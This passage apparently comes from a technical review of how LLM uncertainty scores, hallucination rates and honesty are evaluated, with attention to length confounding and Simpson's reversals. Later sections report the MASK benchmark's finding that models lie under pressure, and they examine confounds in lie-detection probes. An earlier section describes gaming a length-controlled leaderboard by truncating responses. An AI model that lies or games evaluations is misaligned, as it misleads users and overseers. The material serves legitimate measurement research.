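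The arithmetic therefore mostly explains why there were almost no reversals. The one exception could occur because the researchers fitted the ranks on the first half of the data and applied them to the second half, where the alignment was only approximate. The experiment does show that ranks learned from about 700 to 2,800 answers per task carry over well enough to new answers from the same tasks.

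Alignment can't determine which of two methods is better overall when each is better on some tasks. Before alignment, the order of 422 of the 595 pairs of methods depended on the mix of tasks. Ranking among all answers reduced this number only to 347. For those 347 pairs, an evaluator has to decide which tasks matter most.

### Reversals that depend on the labels

The saved outputs came with crude correctness labels. For CoQA, an answer counted as right only if it matched the reference exactly, down to capitalization and punctuation. Movahhedrad and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other sets of labels, one from AlignScore and one from a separate rule for each task. For example, the rule for mathematics compared the final number, and the rule for CoQA required enough words shared with the reference.

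The first half of the data had 62 reversals in which one method won every task. The table shows how many appeared again in the second half, with the same mix of tasks.

| Labels | Still reversed | Still reversed, and the winner still wins every task |
|---|---|---|
| original | 55 | 40 |
| AlignScore | 20 | 0 |
| separate rule for each task | 13 | 9 |

Only 13 of the 62 reversals remained under all three sets of labels. None was still a full Simpson's reversal under AlignScore, because the method that lost on the mix no longer won on all four tasks separately. The test doesn't search for a new mix under each set of labels, so it may miss other reversals.

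CoQA probably explains much of the change. The separate rules altered 676 of its 2,000 labels, compared with 42 in the other three tasks combined. An exact match would also pass the shared-words rule, so nearly all of the CoQA changes must have been from wrong to right. That would lower CoQA's error rate from 63 per cent to about 29 per cent, and turn it from the task with the most errors into the one with the fewest. A score that ranks CoQA answers as more uncertain than the rest would therefore perform better under the original labels than under the new ones.

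The largest reversal fits this explanation. Mean token entropy beat Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a model's internal activations are, on every task. On a mix of roughly half MMLU and half CoQA, it lost by 0.123 with the original labels but won by 0.216 with the separate rules and by 0.307 with AlignScore. An evaluator who adjusted for task without checking the labels would have corrected for an apparent difference in difficulty that came largely from how the answers were marked.

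The 28 per cent figure is therefore specific to these methods, tasks and labels. It also comes from a single model, and the pairs aren't independent, since each method appears in 34 of them. Movahhedrad and colleagues audited four confidence scores for an image classifier. In 15 of 18 comparisons, one score did better on all four families of image distortion, and no mix of the families reversed any of these results. When the same images were divided into 15 types of distortion, one score did better on every type in 14 comparisons. A mix of the types reversed one of those 14 results, by at least 0.05, and three remained unresolved.

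## Trials of uncertainty scores corrected for length

Researchers can correct the uncertainty score instead of the evaluation. Each answer then gets a new score, so a user may decide to check different answers. The simplest correction divides the score by the number of tokens. A more flexible one estimates how the score changes with length and subtracts that trend.

Because an AROC adjusted for exact length can't detect such corrections, trials use pooled measures such as AUROC or the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR). A corrected score can do better on a pooled measure because the correction removed a distortion or because it added information about length.

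### Dividing by the number of tokens

Vashurin and colleagues measured how several uncertainty scores change with the length of answers from Llama 3.1 8B. They used eight translation datasets, XSum (one-sentence summaries of news articles) and the GSM8K mathematics problems. The table gives regression slopes, with both length and score rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so a slope of 0.45 means the score rises by 45 per cent of its range from the shortest answer to the longest.

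| Task | Sequence probability | Perplexity | Mean token entropy | Measured quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| translation | 0.33 to 0.52 | −0.09 to −0.01 | −0.14 to −0.08 | −0.18 to 0.09 |
| summaries | 0.14 | −0.26 | −0.28 | 0.06 |
| mathematics | 0.42 | −0.11 | −0.10 | −0.28 |

Dividing the score by length reversed the trend on all three tasks. On the summaries, perplexity depended on length more strongly than the undivided score did. On the mathematics problems, longer solutions were wrong more often but scored as less uncertain on perplexity and mean token entropy.

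*TokUR* (2025) introduces a score that combines the uncertainty of individual tokens, and tests it on three sets of mathematics problems. Length normalisation lowered the AUROC of both this score and ordinary log-likelihood on all three sets. The paper attributes this drop to a "favorable bias" in the unnormalised scores, which rise with response length, as does the error rate.

*Language Model Cascades* (2024) describes the same overcorrection in systems where a small model answers easy inputs and sends hard ones to a larger model. Ranking inputs by the total log-probability of the small model's answer tends to send those with long answers to the larger model, while using the average can send too many with short answers.

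Length normalisation matters less on short answers. *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (2024) compares scores with and without it in ten settings, four of which used long answers. All ten used 8-billion-parameter models. Normalisation raised the AUROC of predictive entropy, the average negative log-probability of several sampled answers, in nine settings. It lowered the AUROC of semantic entropy in eight. No change was larger than 0.02.

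*Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) also found small and inconsistent differences on short answers to questions about images. It recommends raw probabilities for short answers and length-normalised ones for long answers, where the raw values become extremely small. This leaves open which to use on a benchmark that mixes the two, because switching formulas between tasks would make their scores hard to compare.

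### Subtracting the length trend

Vashurin and colleagues' method, UNCERTAINTY-LINE, estimates the trend from data instead of assuming that the score grows in proportion to length. It fits a straight line to the scores of a training set,

predicted score = α × length + β,

and subtracts the prediction from each new answer's score. The remainder, called the residual, is the corrected score. Suppose the line predicts a score of 6 for a 20-token answer and 12 for a 40-token answer. A 20-token answer that scores 8 gets a corrected score of 2, and a 40-token answer that scores 11 gets −1. The order of the two answers reverses because the short one is more uncertain than usual for its length.

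This first regression needs no correctness labels. Vashurin and colleagues use only this regression for translation, where they expect length to be largely unrelated to quality.

For summaries and mathematics they add a second regression, which does need labels:

predicted quality = δ × length + γ.

The corrected score is the original score minus both the predicted score and the predicted quality. If long solutions have lower predicted quality, less is subtracted from their scores, so they are rated as more uncertain again. The correction is meant to remove only the part of the length trend that is unrelated to quality.

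The method was tested on seven uncertainty scores, using Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B for every task and EuroLLM 9B for translation only. COMET, XComet and MetricX, three models trained for the purpose, graded the translations. AlignScore graded the summaries, and the mathematics answers were marked right or wrong.

### Gains and losses in prediction-rejection ratio

The table gives the average change in PRR after correction. The translation column shows the range over the three quality measures.

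| Score | Translation | Summaries | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| sequence probability | 0.09 to 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| perplexity | 0.02 to 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| mean token entropy | 0.03 to 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| predictive entropy | 0.07 to 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| predictive entropy, length-normalised | 0.00 to 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| disagreement between samples (ROUGE-L) | 0.00 to 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
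| TokenSAR | 0.02 to 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.09 |

TokenSAR averages token log-probabilities, giving more weight to tokens that matter more to the meaning. In translation, the two scores that add up log-probabilities without dividing by length improved the most. For Llama's translations from Finnish, graded by COMET, the PRR of sequence probability rose from 0.19 to 0.47.

Correcting for length also changed the ranking of the uncertainty scores. On Llama's translations, rated by COMET, mean token entropy had the highest PRR on four of the eight datasets before correction. After every score was corrected, it had the highest PRR on all eight.

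Vashurin and colleagues also compare the best uncorrected score with the best corrected one for every combination of translation dataset, model and quality measure. The corrected score was better in 60 of the 72 comparisons, equal to two decimal places in 4 and worse in 8. Five of the 8 losses were on translations from Finnish and two on those from Lithuanian. For the summaries, the best PRR rose from 0.35 to 0.38 with Gemma but stayed at 0.37 with Llama. Llama's perplexity had a slope of −0.26, but removing most of that slope left its PRR unchanged, so a strong length trend doesn't guarantee that a correction will help.

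The losses may come partly from the assumption that translation quality doesn't depend on length. The paper states that most of the relevant p-values are above 0.05, but only 25 of the 72 in its table are. Longer translations from Finnish and Lithuanian had better XComet scores with all three models. An uncertainty score that falls with length therefore partly reflects this better quality, and the first regression removes that information. The assumption can't explain all the losses, because the 2019 Russian dataset shows a similar trend in quality and still gained from the correction.

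Curved trends did not consistently improve on straight lines. On Llama's translations from Czech, the PRR of mean token entropy was 0.58 with a straight line, 0.46 with a quadratic and 0.59 with a cubic. A quadratic can reproduce any straight line, so a drop this large suggests a problem with the fit, which the paper doesn't discuss.

Fitting a line to scores against length also removes only length's effect on the average score. If the scores of long answers vary more, long answers will still be overrepresented at both ends of the ranking by residual.

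### Where the gain on mathematics comes from

The second regression gives every score roughly the same length trend. On Llama's mathematics answers, quality falls by 0.28 from the shortest to the longest, so every corrected uncertainty score should rise by about 0.28 over the same range. The more the correction changed a score's trend, the more its PRR improved.

| Score | Slope before correction | PRR before | PRR after |
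|---|---|---|---|
| sequence probability | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| predictive entropy | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| disagreement between samples | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| predictive entropy, length-normalised | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| mean token entropy | −0.10 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| perplexity | −0.11 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| TokenSAR | −0.11 | 0.30 | 0.38 |

Correcting for length raised the performance of the three scores that fell with length by 0.06 to 0.08, but added almost nothing for scores that already rose with length. Gemma's results follow the same pattern. Much of the improvement therefore probably comes from making the scores reflect that long solutions are more often wrong.

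That is useful to someone deciding which solutions to check, but it is not the same as removing a bias. The comparison with uncorrected scores is also uneven, because only the corrected scores were fitted using quality labels. A fairer baseline would combine each uncorrected score with length, using the same labels. The trial doesn't include this baseline or one that uses length alone.

Vashurin and colleagues repeated the second regression with only about 500 labelled answers, chosen to cover the range of lengths evenly, and every PRR stayed within 0.01 of its value with the full training set.

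### Regression on all answers or on right answers

The AROC's regression also subtracts a length trend, but estimates it from correct answers only, whereas UNCERTAINTY-LINE uses all answers. This difference matters whenever length is related to error.

In the example with 200 answers, 20 per cent of short answers and 80 per cent of long ones are wrong. Suppose score A is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 among right answers and among wrong ones, and doesn't depend on length within either group. An AUROC of 0.75 then requires wrong answers to score 0.95 higher on average than right ones. Long answers still have a higher average score than short ones, because more of them are wrong. The average for short answers is 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19 above the average for right answers, and the average for long answers is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 above the average for right answers.

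A regression on all 200 answers finds this difference of 0.57 and treats it as a length effect. Subtracting it lowers every long answer by 0.57 relative to every short one. The AUROC inside each length group stays at 0.75, but the cross-group pairs change:

| Wrong answer | Right answer | Share of pairs | A before | A after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| same length | same length | 32% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
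| long | short | 64% | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| short | long | 4% | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| **all** | **all** | 100% | 0.75 | 0.66 |

The loss falls on far more pairs than the gain does. A had no length bias, and the correction gave it one.

More generally, if length shifts right and wrong answers equally, the trend that the regression finds is

trend among right answers + (average gap between wrong and right answers) × (change in error rate with length).

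Only the first part is a bias in the score, and it is zero for score A. The second part grows with the score's accuracy, so among scores with equal spread, this regression removes the most from those that detect errors best.

Score B does have a bias to remove, since it ranks every long answer above every short one. Its AUROC is 0.55 among short answers and 0.65 among long ones. If B is also normally distributed with equal spread, the two regressions affect the pooled AUROC as follows.

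| Correction | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| trend from all answers | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| trend from right answers | 0.75 | 0.63 |

Removing the length trend among right answers gives them the same distribution of B scores at both lengths. A long wrong answer then outranks a right answer of either length 65 per cent of the time, and a short one does so 55 per cent of the time. Because 80 of the 100 wrong answers are long, B's pooled AUROC is 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.63.

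Both corrections rank A above B, but only the second matches the AROC's figures. The first understates how well both scores separate answers of the same length.

Fitting the trend to right answers requires labels, and the first regression was designed to work without them. But where quality depends on length, UNCERTAINTY-LINE already needs labels for its second regression, and the same labels would work here too. When quality is graded, as in translation, an evaluator could put length and quality into one regression and subtract only the length part. This would also leave score A unchanged, although errors in the quality measure would mean that some of the problem remained.

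### How far the second regression repairs the score

In the second regression for score A, accuracy falls from 0.8 among short answers to 0.2 among long ones. Subtracting predicted quality therefore raises the scores of long answers by 0.6 relative to those of short ones. This almost cancels the 0.57 that the first regression removed, and A's pooled AUROC returns to 0.75.

The close match is a coincidence that depends on the score's units. The first regression removes 0.6 times the average gap in score between wrong and right answers, while the second adds back 0.6 regardless of the units. The two cancel exactly only if the gap equals 1. Multiplying every score by 10 affects the corrected ranking but not the original one.

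| Standard deviation of A | Removed | Restored | Pooled AUROC after both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.7 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.057 | 0.6 | 0.88 |

The repair is too small to matter in the first row. In the last row, length dominates, and the result matches the 0.88 reached earlier by ranking long answers first and using A within each group. This result is the best of the three for a user with a single threshold, but most of it comes from length.

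Vashurin and colleagues plot scores and quality on scales from 0 to 1, but their equations don't specify a common scale. If the method rescales A so that its lowest and highest values are 0 and 1, the standard deviation of A will be roughly 0.17, and the pooled AUROC will again be about 0.88. The exact result would depend on the most extreme scores in the data. A logistic regression that predicts errors from both the score and length avoids this problem because it estimates how much weight each should get.

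Some scores may need no correction. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) examines a dataset whose responses vary greatly in length. With one model, 27 per cent of the shortest fifth of responses contained made-up content, compared with 85 per cent of the longest fifth. If the rate rose evenly in between, ranking responses only by which fifth they belonged to would detect made-up content with an AUROC of about 0.74. The study found no consistent relation between the uncertainty scores and length. Subtracting a length trend from such scores would remove little bias and could remove some of the signal that helps detect made-up content.

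### Length control in preference leaderboards

Leaderboards that rank models by preference had a similar problem earlier. AlpacaEval gives a model 805 instructions, and a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares each response with one from a baseline model. The win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers the model's response. The judge tends to prefer long responses, so a developer could raise a model's win rate by making the model wordier.

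Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, ask what the win rate would be if both responses had the same length. They model the judge's preference as

logistic(model term + φ × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + instruction term).

The tanh function flattens out, so a very large difference in length counts for little more than a large one. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. The win rate is then recalculated from the fitted model with the length difference set to zero.

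This regression estimates the effect of length alongside the model's own quality, so a good model that writes long answers doesn't automatically lose credit for its quality. UNCERTAINTY-LINE's first regression, which is fitted to all answers, has no term for whether an answer is correct, so it attributes any difference in errors to length.

The regression can still wrongly attribute bad answers to length. Dubois and colleagues describe how a developer could exploit this by truncating a model's responses wherever it performs badly. The model's losses would then coincide with short responses, so the regression would attribute them to length and the correction would remove them. The researchers therefore slightly penalise large values of φ, so that the regression attributes poor performance to the model term first.

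They tested the correction by asking models to be concise or as detailed as possible.

| Model | Original win rate, concise to detailed | Length-controlled, concise to detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline model) | 22.9 to 64.3 | 41.9 to 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 to 24.6 | 23.0 to 23.2 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 9.4 to 23.2 | 21.6 to 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 to 24.4 | 18.2 to 30.3 |
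| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 to 12.8 | 15.8 to 22.0 |

The correction removed most of the variation for the first two models. For the others, the gap in percentage points hardly narrowed, or it grew, although it usually shrank relative to the win rate. Some of the remaining gap may be real, since a concise response can leave out something useful.

The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose responses were just over half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places after length control. Across 38 models, length control raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. The evidence for this improvement is suggestive but not strong (p = 0.07). Human voters may also favour long responses, in which case agreement with them is an imperfect test of whether length bias has been removed.

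LMSYS (2024) later added a similar correction to its Chatbot Arena leaderboard, which ranks models by human votes. The leaderboard fits a Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that one language model beats another depends on the difference between their strengths. "Style control" adds the differences in response length and in the numbers of Markdown headers, bold passages and lists. It uses one length coefficient for all language models, whereas AlpacaEval estimates a separate one for each. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a newer leaderboard that controls for length, formatting and loading time.

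Later work found that developers could still influence the length-controlled win rate. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), researchers trained a version of Llama 3 8B to follow instructions about length. Changing only the requested length moved the model's length-controlled win rate from 23 to 29 per cent. The paper proposes stating the desired length in the instruction, so that the evaluator doesn't have to guess how long a good response should be.

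Overcorrection has also appeared in reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests whether making a right answer concise or wordy changes how often reward models score it above a wrong one. Every model tested had a length bias, but the direction varied. An older model scored wordy right answers above wrong ones, but did no better than chance when the answers kept their normal lengths. Some newer models, whose developers had chosen training data to discourage wordiness, scored concise wrong answers above right ones.

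## Comparisons of honesty measures between models

When two uncertainty scores are computed for the same answers, they share the same labels, so any difference between their AUROCs comes from the scores. Comparisons between language models lack this control because the models write different answers. One model may fail on harder questions, write longer answers or decline to answer more often than the other, any of which can change a measure of honesty even if the models are equally honest.

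Covariate adjustment doesn't solve this by itself, because it weights each length by its share of the wrong answers, and that share differs between models. Score B in the earlier example had an adjusted AUROC of 0.63, with 80 per cent of the wrong answers long. If only 20 per cent of another model's wrong answers were long, the same AUROC at each length would give an adjusted AUROC of 0.57. A fair comparison needs the same weights for both models.

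Adjusting for properties of the question is safer than adjusting for properties of the answer. A question's subject, or the share of other models that fail it, is fixed before either of the compared models responds. Answer length is part of a model's behaviour, so adjusting for it can hide a real difference, for instance if one model makes more mistakes because it adds claims that nobody asked for.

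### What a hallucination rate divides by

Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, compares how often models guess when they can't answer a question. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced the test, which covers 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models get no search tools, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident. A grading model then marks each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If p, i and a are the numbers of partial answers, incorrect answers and abstentions,

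hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a).

The denominator is the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. A lucky guess counts as correct, so the rate excludes it.

The current version has 3,000 questions, which Artificial Analysis runs once per model. In November 2026, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave a rate of 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon.

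These are percentages of different numbers of questions. Carbon answered 58 per cent of the questions correctly and Argon 48 per cent. Opus 5.5's accuracy must be about 65 per cent, given its hallucination rate of 50 per cent and the firm's net score of 48 (the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones).

| Model | Questions failed | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Net score |
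|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35% | 50% | 17% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 42% | 11% | 5% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 52% | 4% | 2% | 46 |

The models probably failed on different questions too. *HalluScore* (2026), another factual benchmark, measured how often pairs of models hallucinate on the same questions. The overlap was only about 66 per cent for two DeepSeek models, and 67 per cent for two versions of Grok 4.

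### A reversal with easy and hard questions

Suppose a test has 200 easy questions and 100 hard ones. A "guess" below is a wrong answer given instead of an abstention.

| | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | fails 10, guesses on 2 (20%) | fails 90, guesses on 45 (50%) | 47 of 100 (47%) |
| Model Y | fails 150, guesses on 45 (30%) | fails 100, guesses on 55 (55%) | 100 of 250 (40%) |

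X guesses less often than Y on both easy and hard questions but has the higher overall rate, which is a Simpson's reversal. Both models guess more on hard questions, and these make up 90 per cent of X's failures but only 40 per cent of Y's. X looks worse overall because it knows the answers to nearly all the easy questions.

Direct standardisation, which epidemiologists use to compare death rates between populations of different ages, gives both models the same weights. Two-thirds of the questions on this test are easy, so X's standardised rate is ⅔ × 20 + ⅓ × 50 = 30 per cent, and Y's is ⅔ × 30 + ⅓ × 55, or about 38 per cent. An evaluator could instead use the mix of questions that one of the models failed.

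| Weights | Easy, hard | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| each model's own failures | differ by model | 47% | 40% |
| the test's questions | 67%, 33% | 30% | 38% |
| X's failures | 10%, 90% | 47% | 53% |
| Y's failures | 60%, 40% | 32% | 40% |

Any shared set of weights puts X ahead, since X has the lower rate in each group.

Standardisation can also make a comparison less precise. X failed only ten easy questions, and the 95 per cent interval for its guessing rate on them runs from about 6 to 51 per cent. Standardising to the test's mix gives this imprecise estimate two-thirds of the weight. The standardised gap of 8 percentage points has a standard error of about 9, so these data wouldn't be enough to conclude that X guesses less.

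The net score divides by the total number of questions, so its denominator doesn't change. X would get 51 and Y −17. But most of that gap comes from X's greater knowledge, so the net score can't replace a measure of guessing. Jackson and colleagues note that a net score of 0, which a model would get by abstaining from every question, would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they tested.

### How much of the published gaps could difficulty explain?

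Difficulty is very unlikely to explain the gap in guessing rates between Opus 5.5 and Carbon. Carbon is less accurate, so it plausibly failed at least as many questions as Opus 5.5 at every level of difficulty. If so, dividing Carbon's wrong answers at each level by Opus 5.5's failures instead of its own would raise its guessing rate or leave it unchanged. Carbon's rate, weighted by Opus 5.5's mix of failures, is therefore at most 13 per cent (Carbon's total of about 140 wrong answers divided by Opus 5.5's total of about 1,040 failures), compared with 50 per cent for Opus 5.5.

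The 9-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Opus 5.5 is less secure. Astra was more accurate than every model except Claude Fable 5.2, so it failed fewer questions than Opus 5.5, and those may have been harder on average. If models guess more on hard questions, as in the example, some of the gap could come from difficulty. The published rates combine all questions, so this confounding is possible but nobody has shown it. Grouping questions by how often other models answer them correctly, then calculating each model's rate within each group, would settle it.

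The mix of questions appears to affect other comparisons between models too. In *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), 29.5 per cent of pairs of open models changed order between science questions and questions on art and sports. The paper ranked the models by accuracy, though, and a reversal between subjects doesn't imply a Simpson's reversal. Jackson and colleagues warn that their grouping of models by knowledge and reliability may not hold for questions of different difficulty.

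In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy from its own question set, revised ambiguous ones and added new ones. GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate was 51 per cent on the old set and 50 per cent on the new one. Removing very easy questions should have little effect on this rate, because its denominator excludes questions that the model answers correctly.

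Some changes are too large for question difficulty to matter much. On the old set, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra guessed on 51 per cent of the questions it failed, down from 92 per cent for its predecessor, with no loss of accuracy. The predecessor must therefore have guessed on at least 84 per cent of any half of the questions it failed, whether hard or easy.

### Knowing less and answering less

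A model may abstain on a question it could have answered correctly. The question still counts as a failure in the denominator, which lowers the rate. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and gives wrong answers to 10 of the other 40. Its rate is 25 per cent (10 of 40) if it gives every answer it knows, but 17 per cent (10 of 60) if it withholds 20 of them.

This makes it hard to interpret Carbon's rise from 4 to 11 per cent. Excluding partial answers, Argon answered about 50 per cent of the questions and Carbon about 63 per cent. Right answers account for 10 of the additional 12 or 13 percentage points, and wrong answers for the other 2 or 3. Carbon may be able to answer more questions correctly than Argon, or it may answer questions that Argon could have answered correctly but didn't.

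Question wording can also matter. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates errors that recur under every phrasing of a question from errors that disappear under an equivalent phrasing. In the second case, the model had access to the answer even when it answered incorrectly.

Comparing models with equal accuracy removes part of the difficulty. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each satisfactorily described 38.8 per cent of the entities they were asked about. Llama hallucinated on 30.0 per cent of the entities and Gemma on 58.7 per cent, because Llama abstained much more often. Artificial Analysis calculates hallucination rates as shares of failures, which would make these figures 49 and 96 per cent. The two models failed equally often, though not necessarily on the same entities.

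*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) proposes the Refusal Index, which should stay stable when a model becomes more or less willing to answer. The index is the rank correlation, across questions, between a model's probability of refusing and its probability of being wrong if it answered. A model that refuses 10 per cent of questions can score as well as one that refuses 50 per cent if both refuse the questions they are most likely to get wrong. But the index compares questions with one another, so it can depend on how widely their difficulty varies. Comparing two models therefore requires the same questions, and even those may vary more in difficulty for one model than for the other.

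### How MASK separates honesty from accuracy

A hallucination rate can't distinguish a mistake from a lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compares what a model states under pressure with what it states when asked neutrally, rather than with the truth. Each of the 1,500 examples pairs a proposition, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, with a prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate it, such as a request for a favourable press statement.

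The test has three steps:

1. The evaluator gives the model the pressure prompt, and separately asks about the same proposition three times without pressure. Yes-or-no propositions get two further indirect questions.
2. An LM judge extracts the value that each response gives for the proposition. If the neutral answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief.
3. A program compares the statement under pressure with the belief to measure honesty, and the belief with the truth to measure accuracy.

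A model that repeats its belief about the poverty rate under pressure is honest, even if the belief is wrong. Among the ten models in the paper's main ranking, all from early 2025 or before, the share of examples in which the model lied ranged from 27 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 per cent for Grok 2. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. A benchmark that treated accuracy as honesty would have ranked the larger models as more honest.

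MASK's honesty score may still depend on knowledge. When a model has no consistent belief, the example can't count as a lie, but it stays in the denominator. Suppose two models each lie in half of the examples where they have a consistent belief. If one has such a belief in 90 per cent of examples and the other in 60 per cent, their lying rates are 45 and 30 per cent. The more knowledgeable model looks less honest because it has more opportunities to lie. This could account for some of the negative correlation with computation, but the published correlation doesn't show how much.

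Dividing by the number of examples where each model has a belief would put both models at 50 per cent. It would also mean judging the two models on different propositions, which is the same problem that hallucination rates have. As a better check, an evaluator could test whether larger models also lie more often on the MASK examples with "situation-provided facts". According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), these examples state the relevant facts in the prompt, so they need no questions about belief.

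Evasion creates a similar ambiguity. Ren and colleagues don't count an evasive answer as a lie, so a model can raise its score by avoiding the question. They therefore report evasions alongside lies and honest statements. No model was explicitly honest in more than 46 per cent of examples. Human labels agreed with the automated judge in 86.4 per cent of 150 examples. The study covered 30 models, and an average of five examples per model is too few to tell whether the judge makes more mistakes with one model's answers than another's.

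### Testing detectors of lies

A lie detector for a language model is usually a probe that scores each statement using the model's activations. Researchers can evaluate the detector with an AUROC, treating lies as cases and honest statements as controls. The main difficulty is that lies and honest statements may differ in ways other than honesty.

One such difference is truth. Suppose a model's beliefs about yes-or-no propositions are right with probability q, both when it lies and when it is honest. A lie is false with probability q, because a model that denies a mistaken belief states the truth by accident. An honest statement is false with probability 1 − q. A detector that recognises only false statements, and nothing about lying, has an AUROC of

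q² + q(1 − q) = q.

The detector's AUROC equals the model's accuracy, so it would score 0.90 on a model that is right 90 per cent of the time and 0.60 on one that is right 60 per cent of the time. The difference between these scores would reflect what the models know, not how well the detector recognises lies.

A test can reduce this confounding by including false statements that aren't lies. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) re-evaluates eight published probes on a dataset of personas that contradict the facts, keeping each probe's original design and the position where it reads activations. The paper reports failures in role-play and spurious correlations, so confounding in lie detectors occurs in practice.

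The probes' training data also differ in how much they control for. One of the eight probes learns from instructions to be honest or dishonest, so it could learn to recognise the instruction. Another, by Cundy and Gleave, learns from truthful and dishonest responses to the same prompt. This matched design removes differences between prompts but not between responses, including differences in length.

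Evaluating a lie-detection probe needs a baseline that uses only response length. If a dataset took its lies from press statements and its honest answers from direct questions, token count alone would separate most of them. If token count does nearly as well as the probe on the same statements, the next step is to test the probe on lies and honest statements of similar length.

*Caught in the Act* (2025) uses a text-only baseline in which GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini score each argument for deception without access to the activations that the probes use. If a probe does no better than this baseline, the activations may add little to the text. However, a strong text-only result doesn't prove that the dataset is confounded, because the classifier may be using factual knowledge to recognise false claims. A baseline that uses only length is easier to interpret because it can't draw on such knowledge.

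The performance of the text-only baseline also depends on how well the evaluator designs it. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025), a study of deceptive writing in several languages, prompts language models to judge a text first without examples and then with them, including examples chosen for their linguistic similarity to the text. An evaluator who tunes the probe but tries only one prompt for the text-only baseline will tend to overstate the value of activations.

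*Caught in the Act* adds two checks on what its probes learn. One repeatedly removes the direction in the activations that a probe uses and trains another probe on the rest. The other measures which inputs contribute to the decision. Neither check compares statements of the same length, so they can't replace an adjusted AUROC.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) estimates an upper bound on probe performance for each dataset by training a new probe on half of the dataset and testing it on the other half. An AUROC of 0.70 is more impressive if this upper bound is 0.75 than if it is 0.95. But the new probe can exploit any confounder present in both halves. If lies in the dataset are longer than honest responses, the probe can use length to detect them, which raises the upper bound.

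### Knowing and knowing that one knows

Psychologists faced a related problem when they compared how well people judge their own answers. In signal detection theory, d′ measures how well someone tells two alternatives apart, such as whether a faint tone was present or absent. It is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average evidence for each alternative. The AUROC of the person's confidence ratings measures how well their confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones.

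The AUROC of confidence rises with d′, even for ideal observers that base both their answers and their confidence on all the evidence they have. An ideal observer with a d′ of 1 gets 69 per cent of answers right, and its confidence has an AUROC of 0.66. One with a d′ of 2 gets 84 per cent right, and its confidence has an AUROC of 0.80.

The M-ratio measures how well a person's confidence distinguishes their right answers from their wrong ones, relative to how well they perform the task. It is meta-d′ divided by the person's actual d′, where meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. An ideal observer has an M-ratio of 1, and a person whose confidence reflects only part of the available evidence scores below 1.

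Recent papers apply these ideas from psychology to language models, including *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) and Cacioli's *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026). Cacioli tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, using the average log-probability per token as confidence. The first version of the paper reported M-ratios, but a later one dropped them. Calculating d′ requires a choice between two alternatives, which open-ended questions don't offer. If right and wrong answers are used as the two alternatives, d′ and meta-d′ come from the same table, which forces their ratio close to 1.

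Cacioli replaced the M-ratio with the mutual information between confidence and correctness, divided by the entropy of correctness. This is the fraction by which knowing the confidence reduces uncertainty about whether an answer is right. The new measure works for open-ended questions but, unlike the M-ratio, doesn't adjust for ability, so the two ideal observers would score about 0.06 and 0.19. In Cacioli's data, it ranked the four models in the same order as AUROC. With one answer per question at each temperature, either measure can also reflect differences in question difficulty.

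### A ranking of models that changed with the labels

Cacioli's study most clearly demonstrates length confounding in a comparison between models. A program produced the original labels, accepting an answer if its text exactly matched or closely resembled a reference answer. It often rejected correct answers inside longer sentences. People who marked 1,200 answers found that the program had missed 53 per cent of one model's correct answers and 26 per cent of another's.

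The corrected program also accepts an answer that contains the reference. The table shows the results on TriviaQA.

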